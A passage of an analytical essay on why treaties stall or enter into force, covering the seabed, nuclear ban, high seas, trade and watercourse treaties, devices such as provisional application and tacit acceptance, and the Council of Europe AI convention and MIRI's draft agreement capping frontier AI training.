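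The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks on Part XI of the Convention on the Law of the Sea in July 1990. Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, so the convention would take effect on 16 November 1994. On 28 July 1994, less than four months before that deadline, the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that changed how Part XI would work.

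The approaching entry into force is probably a better explanation for when the talks ended than for why they began. When they began in 1990, the sixtieth ratification was still years away. The Cold War was ending, many developing countries had become friendlier to private investment, and low metal prices had made seabed mining look remote, so both sides could make concessions without losing much. A new American administration also took a more active part from 1993. But none of this set a deadline, and because nobody was ready to start mining, the talks could easily have gone on for another decade without one.

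The 1994 agreement met most of Reagan's objections. It dropped the forced sale of technology, the limits on output and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which would instead have to start through joint ventures. It also removed the rule that let three-quarters of the parties change the system for everyone. It reserved a council seat for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, which meant the United States.

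Most of the missing major states then joined:

| State | Ratified the convention |
| --- | --- |
| Germany | October 1994 |
| India | June 1995 |
| France | April 1996 |
| China | June 1996 |
| Japan | June 1996 |
| Russia | March 1997 |
| United Kingdom | July 1997 |

The new agreement also had a more selective threshold than the convention it altered. It needed forty states, including at least seven from a group that had invested in exploring the seabed, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. The convention had reached its threshold without the states that would pay, so governments made the agreement's entry into force depend on some of them. It took effect on 28 July 1996.

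The seat reserved for the United States is still empty. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, and Clinton sent it and the convention to the Senate that October. The Foreign Relations Committee backed them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In July 2012 the number of senators publicly opposed reached thirty-four, enough to block approval. Opponents object to giving an international body authority over American companies and part of the revenue from oil and gas on the outer continental shelf. They also argue that the United States already has the navigation rights it wants, because customary law requires all states to respect them.

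A state that holds out for better terms should ratify soon after getting them. Germany, France, Britain and Japan did so within three years, but the United States still has not ratified, more than thirty years after winning its concessions. The government that negotiated them could not get the Senate's consent, so the other states made concessions without getting the American ratification they wanted in return.

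The United States has lost much less by staying out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea than it would have by staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has moved to license seabed mining by itself. National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) describes an American rule, completed on 21 January 2026, to speed up permits for mining beyond US jurisdiction. This could still hurt the United States if other countries refuse to recognise the permits, but Part XI gives them no ready penalty like the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade in chemicals.

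### Carrying on without the major states

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since January 2021. Parties may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. The treaty's supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to join soon.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which ended in December 2026. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, counts 75 parties and another 26 states that have only signed. Growth has slowed, with only two parties added since February 2025, when the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* listed 73. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds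 that the treaty has gained parties more slowly than the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction had at the same age. It also counts 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, 29 of them in Europe.

The treaty has so far done more to help people harmed by past tests than to reduce arsenals. At the review conference the parties agreed on a UN-run programme to match affected communities with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the treaty, said the conference had also influenced two of the absent powers, Britain and France. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans, and France had widened its compensation law. The timing is consistent with her claim, but both countries have long faced pressure from their own veterans and victims.

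Joining the nuclear weapons ban changed little for most of its parties, which had already renounced the weapons. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable, as the landmine ban did for landmines, but five years is too short to judge that. For now, a nuclear power loses nothing concrete by staying out, because the treaty imposes no trade limits and its meetings make no decisions that a nuclear power much needs to influence.

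States have more to gain from joining the High Seas Treaty. It governs conservation in waters beyond national jurisdiction, which cover nearly half of the planet's surface, and only its parties can vote on how it will work. The treaty received its sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025 and took effect 120 days later. When it was halfway to sixty, the research institute ICAS listed the United States, China and Russia among the major maritime powers that had not ratified it.

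China then changed its position and deposited its ratification on 15 December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025). By then the start date was already certain. China is competing with Chile and Belgium to host the treaty's secretariat. The parties will choose the host at their first conference in January 2027, and China would find it hard to ask for their votes if it were not a party itself. Being a party seems to have had the same attraction for China as a place in the chemical weapons organisation had for the United States, though China has not said that it ratified for this reason.

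The conference has created a second deadline. A ratification takes thirty days to have effect, so a state must deposit it by 12 December 2026 to be a party when the conference opens on 11 January. The count of parties seems to respond to such dates:

| Date | Parties |
| --- | --- |
| 19 September 2025 | 60 |
| 16 January 2026, the day before the start | 83 |
| 24 March 2026 | 86 |
| 23 September 2026 | 100 |
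| October 2026 | 104 |

Twenty-three states joined the High Seas Treaty in the four months before it took effect, and only three in the two months after. The pace then picked up, and six states, including Germany, Canada and Australia, joined during one week of the UN General Assembly in September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Some of this bunching must come from states bringing forward ratifications they would have made anyway.

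Deadlines also do little to speed up a government that cannot get its legislature to act. France's envoy for the oceans publicly warned South Africa not to "get left at the dock", but the treaty had been stuck in the South African cabinet for more than a year. Daily Maverick's *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (2026) quotes a member of the responsible parliamentary committee who expected approval to take months, with no sitting likely before late January. At the start of December, Peru's Senate had also yet to debate the treaty.

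The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, so it can attend the conference only as an observer. But on 24 November the Trump administration declared its support for the Chilean and Belgian bids to host the secretariat, according to La República's *Tratado de Alta Mar* (2026). Presumably it does not want the secretariat in China. A major state with friends among the parties can still have some influence from outside, so lacking a vote matters less.

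The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* explains that companies must already assess the environmental harm of planned activities, and that researchers must share findings about ocean organisms with commercial uses. Although the treaty is in force, its best-known purpose, and the one most supporters wanted, is to create protected areas on the high seas. That has to wait for the second conference at the earliest, because the scientific body that reviews proposals does not exist yet. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* reports that preparatory talks did not produce agreement on whether the first conference could elect that body's members.

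### Low thresholds that did not help

In March 1948, fifty-three governments signed the final act of a conference in Havana that had written a charter for an International Trade Organization. The organization was meant to stand beside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and its charter covered tariffs, employment, investment and cartels. The charter's conditions for entry into force were unusually easy to meet. At first it required acceptance by a majority of those governments, or twenty-seven. After a year, twenty would be enough. If the charter was still not in force by 30 September 1949, the governments that had accepted it could meet and decide whether to bring it into force.

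The Havana Charter never received enough acceptances to enter into force. Liberia accepted it outright, and Australia accepted on condition that the United States and Britain did too. Britain and most of the others were waiting for the United States. An organisation to open up trade was worth little to them without the United States, which was the largest market and their main source of the goods and dollars they needed after the war.

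President Truman sent the charter to Congress in April 1949. Some American business groups complained that it would expose them to imports, and others that its exceptions let foreign governments restrict trade. Congress was also busy with European recovery and the new Atlantic alliance. In December 1950 the administration announced that it would stop asking for approval. By then the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments were already applying provisionally, had given exporters much of what they wanted, so fewer people had a reason to campaign for the charter.

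By the autumn of 1949 the charter had almost no entry-into-force threshold left, and its history resembles the earlier example in which every state copies one leader. No rule required American participation, but the other governments saw no point in a trade organisation without the United States. Governments later abandoned the tax convention in much the same way.

The 1997 Watercourses Convention needed 35 ratifications to enter into force and did not depend on any major state joining first. Its general rules require states to use rivers that cross borders equitably and to take steps to avoid significant harm to their neighbours. The General Assembly adopted it on 21 May 1997 by 103 votes to 3, but it did not reach 35 ratifications until Vietnam joined on 19 May 2014.

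*The Barriers to Entry into Force*, on the UN Watercourses Convention website, gives three reasons for the convention's delay. The convention came at the end of a decade crowded with environmental agreements, and small ministries could not handle them all. Few people other than specialist lawyers had heard of it. And no government or international body promoted it until the conservation group WWF started a campaign in 2006. The ratification dates are consistent with the third reason. Fourteen states joined in the nine and a half years to the end of 2006 and twenty-one in the next seven and a half, so the yearly rate nearly doubled.

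WWF supports the website, however, and later became the treaty's champion, so blaming the delay on the lack of a champion makes WWF look good. The text itself also gave governments reasons to hesitate. Some upstream states feared that the duty to avoid harm would let downstream neighbours block their dams, while some downstream states feared that "equitable" use would justify those dams. China, Turkey and Burundi, all upstream on important rivers, cast the three votes against the treaty. Many other governments could get what they needed from an agreement on their own river. A campaign can draw a treaty to the attention of governments that have never considered it, but it probably has little effect on those that have considered it and prefer to stay out.

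Unlike the chemical weapons and high seas treaties, the Watercourses Convention also gave states no reason to join by a particular date. A state that joined in 2010 instead of 2000 lost no trade and missed no founding conference, because none was expected soon.

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and it will need sixty ratifications to enter into force. But it cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that the central disagreement is over anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developed countries want users to have it, but developing countries fear that they would then hand over the data with no guarantee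 of getting the vaccines.

Negotiators missed their first target, the May 2026 assembly, and met again in July, September and November. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations see no reason to rush, given the stakes. On 13 November the governments confirmed that they aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be two years after they adopted the agreement, and ratification would still have to begin.

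Governments adopted the main text first so they could record what they had agreed while memories of COVID-19 were fresh, but they left the hardest issue to negotiate later. A lower threshold would not have shortened the delay so far.

### What a collection of histories can show

In the histories of these seven treaties, a major state was most likely to join when other states had fixed a date on which it stood to lose something it could not get elsewhere. This reading is reasonable, but seven treaties are a poor basis for estimating how often such patterns occur.

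Scholars write about interesting treaties, and a treaty that stalls for decades is more interesting than one that quietly takes effect. Suppose that ninety of a hundred treaties enter into force within five years and ten stall. If historians write about eight of the stalled treaties and nine of the others, stalled treaties make up almost half of the histories but only a tenth of all the treaties. Someone who read all seventeen histories would greatly overestimate how often treaties stall. If several of the stalled treaties involved the United States, the reader might also conclude that American reluctance usually stops a treaty, without having read about the treaties that went ahead despite it.

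Another problem is that the seven treaties in this section were selected for their different outcomes, so they cannot show how likely such a treaty is to draw in the major states.

A single history can still disprove a general claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can enter into force after a set number of ratifications and still bring in the largest possessors of the weapons, and the trade charter shows that a treaty with a very low threshold can fail to enter into force. Histories can also establish the order of events. Guyana ratified before governments revised the seabed rules, and Hungary ratified before the Senate voted, so the deadlines set by those ratifications could have been causes of the revision and the vote. A history may also record what people expected before they knew the result, such as Parachini's doubts about the test ban.

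Comparisons within one treaty are safer than comparisons between two. Ratifications of the chemical weapons and high seas treaties sped up as a start date became foreseeable, while the text and obligations stayed the same. This evidence avoids the bias of looking only at famous failures, but it still relies on two treaties picked with start dates that mattered. A fairer test would take a random sample of the treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General and check whether ratifications also cluster before the start dates of those nobody has written about.

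## Legal devices that shorten the wait

Lawyers have found several ways to bring a treaty into force, or update it, without waiting for supportive governments that are slow to ratify. It is less clear whether any of these devices help when a major state opposes the treaty.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. Until then, it must carry out the provisions concerned as if the treaty were in force, which is far more than Article 18 requires of a signatory.

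Provisional application suits treaties with a deadline. The European Union and the United Kingdom finished their trade agreement on 24 December 2020, a week before the old arrangements expired, so the European Parliament had no time to vote. According to the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), they applied it provisionally from 1 January to 30 April 2021, and it entered into force the next day. The practice is routine in some regions. The Commission cites a collection of 59 treaties among West African states, all but 11 of which provided for it.

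The longest-running example of provisional application is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which twenty-three governments negotiated in 1947. To enter into force, it needed acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of the group's trade. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948 instead of waiting, and the others soon followed. The agreement never reached the 85 per cent threshold. It had 128 members by the end of 1994, and the World Trade Organization replaced it the following year, after 47 years of provisional application.

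Governments could join the GATT quickly, without first asking their parliaments to change existing laws, because they had to apply many of its rules only as far as those laws allowed. This also let old exceptions survive for decades. Until 1979, for example, the United States could put extra duties on many subsidised imports without the proof of harm to American producers that the agreement otherwise required.

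The president brought the United States into the GATT under authority Congress had already given him to negotiate tariff cuts, so provisional application did not have to overcome American opposition. The International Trade Organization's charter needed new approval from Congress, which never came.

The International Law Commission warns that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures", and that a state's own law may limit it. A dispute over the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, shows how uncertain those limits can be. Signatories agreed to apply the treaty provisionally as far as their constitutions, laws and regulations allowed. Russia signed but never ratified, and shareholders in Yukos, an oil company the Russian state had broken up, brought a claim against Russia under the treaty.

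In 2009 arbitrators held that Russia was bound by the whole treaty because Russian law allowed provisional application in general, and in 2014 they awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016. It held that Russia was bound only by provisions compatible with Russian law, and that the arbitration provision was incompatible. An appeal court reinstated the awards in 2020. This history gives governments good reason to consult their parliaments before agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally, which would use up some of the time that provisional application is meant to save.

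Provisional application can also lapse. The United States provisionally applied the 1994 seabed agreement, but its provisional membership of the Seabed Authority ended in 1998 because the Senate still had not approved the treaty.

Willing states can sometimes use provisional application to work around a holdout. A 2004 protocol to speed up the European Court of Human Rights needed ratification by every party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and by late 2006 only Russia had not ratified. In 2009 the parties agreed that each state could provisionally accept some of the new procedures for cases against itself, including one that let a single judge reject plainly inadmissible complaints. Russia ratified the following year. This worked because the court could handle complaints against Germany, for example, more quickly whatever Russia did, whereas a limit on weapons usually cannot be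 applied state by state.

### Counting silence as consent

In early shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* explains that amending a convention therefore often took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, and none received enough acceptances to take effect.

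The IMO responded with tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first. Suppose a convention has 120 parties, of which 40 accept an amendment, 10 oppose it and 70 never decide. Under the old rule, the amendment would need 80 acceptances and would be 40 short. Under tacit acceptance, if blocking the amendment requires objections from more than a third of the parties, it takes effect because only 10 object and at least 41 would have to.

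The 1974 safety convention uses this procedure for most of its technical parts. Parties have two years to object, which the responsible committee can shorten to one. An amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The IMO says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Governments have amended the convention dozens of times, which suggests that the change solved the problem of inattention.

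The organisation's net-zero rules for shipping are a test of whether tacit acceptance also works against determined opposition. The rules would limit greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. They would amend an annex of the main treaty on pollution from ships, so no state would have to ratify them, and thirty-four American senators could not delay them. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) says the rules would enter into force 16 months after adoption.

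Adoption, however, needs a two-thirds majority of the annex's parties present and voting. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 and were due to adopt it that October. According to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge. Governments then voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

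In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the spring meeting 59 states supported the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, as Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reported. Researchers at University College London saw this as a recovery because support had grown since October. But if those 110 states had voted the same way on adoption, the framework would have fallen short, with 59 votes (54 per cent) instead of the 74 it needed.

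Governments had reserved 4 December 2026 for a possible adoption vote, but the IMO instead extended its regular committee meeting through that day (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026), so the period for objections has still not begun. The committee agreed on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several ways. For example, it leaves the emission targets open and would let shipping companies invest in their own green projects instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would start in 2029 rather than 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Governments would need to approve the new text in April 2027 and adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

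The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree afterwards on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Tonga complained that governments were "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

Tacit acceptance may have made adoption harder. If the rules had needed ratification, an opponent could have let others adopt them and then stayed out. Under tacit acceptance, a party can exempt itself by objecting, but its ships would probably still have to follow the rules when they called at other parties' ports. Opponents therefore had a strong reason to stop the rules before adoption.

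They could also have blocked the amendment afterwards, through objections from a third of the annex's parties. The annex has a little over a hundred parties, so if most of the 51 states that wanted to reopen the framework are parties and had objected, the amendment would have failed. Ship & Bunker reports that some delegations also argue that the annex cannot include compulsory payments. If they are right, the charge would need a different legal route, and states might have to ratify it.

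### Changing the details without ratification

Negotiators often put lists, limits and technical standards in annexes that are easier to amend than the treaty's main text. In 2019, for instance, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family of nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect about six months later, and no parliament had to ratify it.

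The Montreal Protocol allows a close comparison of the two methods. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties tightened the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, which they can do for every party without ratification. The new limits took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting, the parties added new chemicals and created the fund for developing countries. These changes needed twenty ratifications and took effect in August 1992, seventeen months after the tighter limits. Some of the gap may be due to the content, since new chemicals and payments were probably harder to accept than tighter limits.

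Researchers who coded 691 environmental treaties found amendment rules in 335 of them. The treaties contained 491 separate procedures, including 163 specifically for annexes. The procedures fall into four groups:

| What an amendment requires | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent of every party | About 33% | 0.87 |
| Adoption by every party, but each can then stay outside the change | 20% | 0.62 |
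| Adoption by a majority, and each party can stay outside the change | 39% | 2.75 |
| Adoption by a majority, and parties must accept the change or leave the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

Treaties with no amendment procedure averaged only 0.10 amendments. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules, because negotiators have more reason to make a list easy to change when they expect it to change often.

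The usual drawback of an easy procedure is that parties end up with different obligations. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 banned or restricted substances, and the parties later added 20 more. Australia accepted none of the additions, India accepted eight and China accepted eleven. A few refusals can leave the old rule in force between many parties. If two of six parties reject a change, the old rule still applies in nine of the fifteen possible pairs.

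States rarely let a majority impose new duties on an unwilling party. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind an objecting state that stayed in the treaty, and most of these concern minor matters. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to require every party's consent to an amendment. So although an annex can spare governments from ratifying repeatedly, major states tend to keep their veto over what goes into it.

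### Avoiding the Senate

American presidents can commit the country through executive agreements, which do not need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Some rest on the president's own powers, and others on an earlier treaty or on a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Such a law allows the United States to join an agreement that has majority support in both houses but falls short of two-thirds in the Senate. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, five votes fewer than a treaty would have needed.

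When existing law already allows the government to comply with an agreement, a US president may not need Congress's approval to join it. The Minamata Convention on mercury opened for signature in October 2013, and the United States became the first party that November by joining through an executive agreement. Seeking the Senate's consent could have taken years.

A successor can easily undo such a decision. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and President Trump ordered another withdrawal on the first day of his second term. Senate approval would have offered only limited protection, because presidents also withdraw from treaties the Senate has approved. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 votes to 2. A two-thirds vote may still help, because it requires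 support from both parties, and a new president is less likely to abandon a treaty with that support.

Executive agreements are less useful for arms control. American law bars the president from agreeing to limit the country's weapons in any militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. In 1972, Congress passed such an act to approve a temporary limit on missile launchers. An act of Congress would not have saved the nuclear test ban in 1999, because only 48 senators supported it, short of a simple majority.

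### Waiving the threshold and ratifying together

Negotiators can also include a waiver in the treaty that lets states bypass the threshold. The waiver that Australia proposed for the test ban came from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco. That treaty required ratification by every state in Latin America and the Caribbean, and by the nuclear powers and other outside states covered by its two protocols. But each ratifying state could waive these conditions for itself and be bound at once. By 1969 eleven states had done so, enough to set up the treaty's agency. The last state in the region to ratify was Cuba, in 2002, so the waiver brought the treaty into operation more than thirty years early for the states that used it.

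The waiver did little to bind the two states with the most advanced nuclear programmes in the region. Brazil ratified in 1968 without using it, so it was not bound, and Argentina did not ratify. Neither fully accepted the treaty until 1994, three years after they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. As with the 1963 test ban, the most important states first reached agreement with each other.

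Other treaties let the states that have ratified them agree to put them into effect after a certain date, even if the threshold has not been met. Governments used such a clause to bring the 1994 agreement on tropical timber into force provisionally in January 1997. The charter of the International Trade Organization had a similar clause, but the organization was never established.

A waiver can also weaken the incentive to ratify that a threshold creates. Barrett doubted that states would abandon a treaty that was one member short, and with a waiver clause they know in advance that they need not. A state that would have ratified only because the treaty could not enter into force without it can then stay out and free ride.

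States that mainly fear moving first can deposit their ratifications on the same day, as China and the United States did with the Paris Agreement. This requires no special clause in the treaty. Argentina and Chile completed their acceptance of the Tlatelolco treaty on the same day in January 1994, so neither had to be bound before the other. But both governments must have domestic approval ready, so a joint date can make the faster one wait for the slower.

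### Which delays remain

| Device | Delay it can remove | What can still block progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional application | Waiting for parliaments or for the threshold | A state that refuses to take part, or whose law forbids it |
| Tacit acceptance | Governments that never get round to accepting | Too few votes for adoption, or too many objections |
| Easily changed annexes | Repeated ratification of updates | Duties that do not belong in the annex, and parties that opt out |
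| Executive agreements | The Senate's two-thirds vote | An unwilling president or Congress, or a later president |
| Waivers | Waiting for states the others can do without | A state whose absence makes the treaty pointless |
| Same-day ratification | Fear of being bound first | A government that cannot get approval or does not want to join |

Most of these devices deal with procedural or legislative delay, and they need the consent of the states concerned at some stage. A major state that refuses can decline to apply a treaty provisionally, organise votes against an amendment or simply not ratify. Waivers are the main exception because they let the other states go ahead without that state, but they do not change its conduct. To change it, the other states would have to offer concessions or penalise staying out, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did by limiting trade with non-parties.

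## What existing and proposed AI agreements say about taking effect

The first international treaty on AI needs only five ratifications to enter into force, and none of them has to come from a major state. By late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, it had received one. The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, adopted on 17 May 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union.

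### Four ratifications short

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. According to LexBlog, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last ratification needed arrived on 10 March, the convention would take effect on 1 July.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the European Union. Only the European Union has ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), twenty months after signing. The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's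 *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The European Union has 27 member countries, but its ratification counts as only one of the five required. It does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the Union is not a member. None of the Union's countries has signed separately, so those three will probably come from the fifteen Council members that have signed. Together with the Union's, ratifications by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and any other signatory, such as Uruguay, would be enough, so neither the United States nor Britain can block the convention by staying out.

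*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports two explanations for the delay, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. One is the usual wait for domestic approval. The other is that governments already get much of what they want by signing, since they can say they support the first AI treaty. Once the convention entered into force, a conference of the parties would begin work. It could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the convention, monitor how parties carry it out and perhaps build shared expectations over time.

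For the chemical weapons and high seas treaties, a seat at the first conference seems to have been a reason to join. This is compatible with reluctance to bring a treaty into force, because a government may hesitate to help fix the date but want a seat once other states have fixed it. There is little evidence so far that reluctance is the main cause of the delay here, because two years is not long for a treaty to take effect, and the Vienna Convention took more than ten.

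### Why it would not limit frontier AI

Even in force, the convention would place no specific duty on the companies that train the most capable systems. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes it as flexible, technology-neutral and based on principles. The convention therefore sets no compute cap, a legal limit on the computing operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Hoxtell also expects exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

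Each party must address the risks that private companies create, but the private-sector exemption lets it choose between applying the convention's own obligations to them and taking other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The European Union will rely on its AI Act. Private companies build most frontier AI, yet a party could comply without imposing the convention's obligations on any of them. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this a get-out clause.

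The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and those duties would remain if the convention never took effect. Few other countries have such laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places with no frontier developer. Among those outside the EU, it found none that legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

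China took no part in negotiating the convention. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-members that did, none from continental East Asia, and five of the eleven have signed. According to LexBlog, any state can apply to join, but the signatories must approve it unanimously. China, one of the two countries where companies build most frontier models, therefore has no simple way to join.

### A draft that starts with two states

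The most detailed proposal for limiting frontier AI starts with the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary. The text has no legal status, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

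The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility. This chip limit complements the training limits because, by MIRI's estimate, sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

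By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. The agreement would let them keep using models that existed when it took effect, but would limit further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP. The date of entry into force would therefore determine which models were exempt from the main ban.

No article of the agreement states how many governments, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect. Several deadlines depend on the date it takes effect. Parties would have 120 days from then to find their large chip clusters, move them into monitored facilities and hand over a register of them. The first review conference would follow after three years.

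If governments adopted the text unchanged, the Vienna Convention's default of unanimous consent would apply. That would suit a deal between two governments, and MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues probably did not choose this default deliberately, since they offer the text as an illustration and leave many details to negotiators.

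### Who could block decisions

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier draft has nearly the same technical limits but shares power much more widely.

| | Earlier draft | 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China, at first |
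| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Majority of the council | Both governments |
| Changing the training limits | Majority, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | Technical body, but either government can veto |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency is silent for 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Exceptions for uses such as medicine | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, but either government can veto |
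| Who pays the regular budget | All parties | Members of the council |

In the earlier draft, the five permanent members would have no veto. The council could meet with ten members present, and six of them could change a training limit even if the United States and China both voted against it. The draft's rule for medium-sized runs also resembles tacit acceptance, but the agency could extend its review any number of times, so a slow agency could still delay a project.

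Under the later text, neither the United States nor China could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects their actual power over AI, and that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change. A company in France or Japan would need permission from both countries for a medium-sized training run, though its own government might have no seat on the council.

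The consensus rule also lets the United States and China each block decisions against themselves, such as an inspection of an American data centre or a finding that China had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft has both countries check compliance independently with their own intelligence agencies. It would also let any party take "protective actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. These could range from cyber operations to military strikes, normally after sanctions and other measures had failed. The council would review these actions, but either founding member could block a condemnation of its own actions.

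### Changing and ending the limits

Training limits would need frequent revision because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take nine times as much computing today. The agreement would restrict research on such methods to slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue.

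In both drafts, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. For example, if researchers discovered a much more efficient training method, the head could lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the council could keep the lower threshold. Under the later draft, either the United States or China could restore the old one after thirty days by withholding its approval.

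Changes to the main articles of the 2025 agreement would take effect as soon as the council agreed, without further ratification. The other parties could suggest amendments but could not vote on them or opt out of a particular change. Environmental treaties, as described earlier, rarely bind a state to an amendment it objects to. MIRI's commentary describes amendments as needing substantial support from the parties, but the article requires only the council's consent. American senators would probably expect to vote before the president agreed to rewrite the main text.

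The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits after several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The other conditions they mention are broad agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. These conditions appear only in the explanation, and the articles contain no test for deciding when the danger has passed.

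The council's consensus rule would make it hard to weaken the limits under short-term pressure, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. The rule would also let either founding member keep the limits in place, whether out of caution or to hold back a rival, after the other had concluded that they were no longer needed. The other government would then have to persuade it or leave.

### What leaving or staying out would cost

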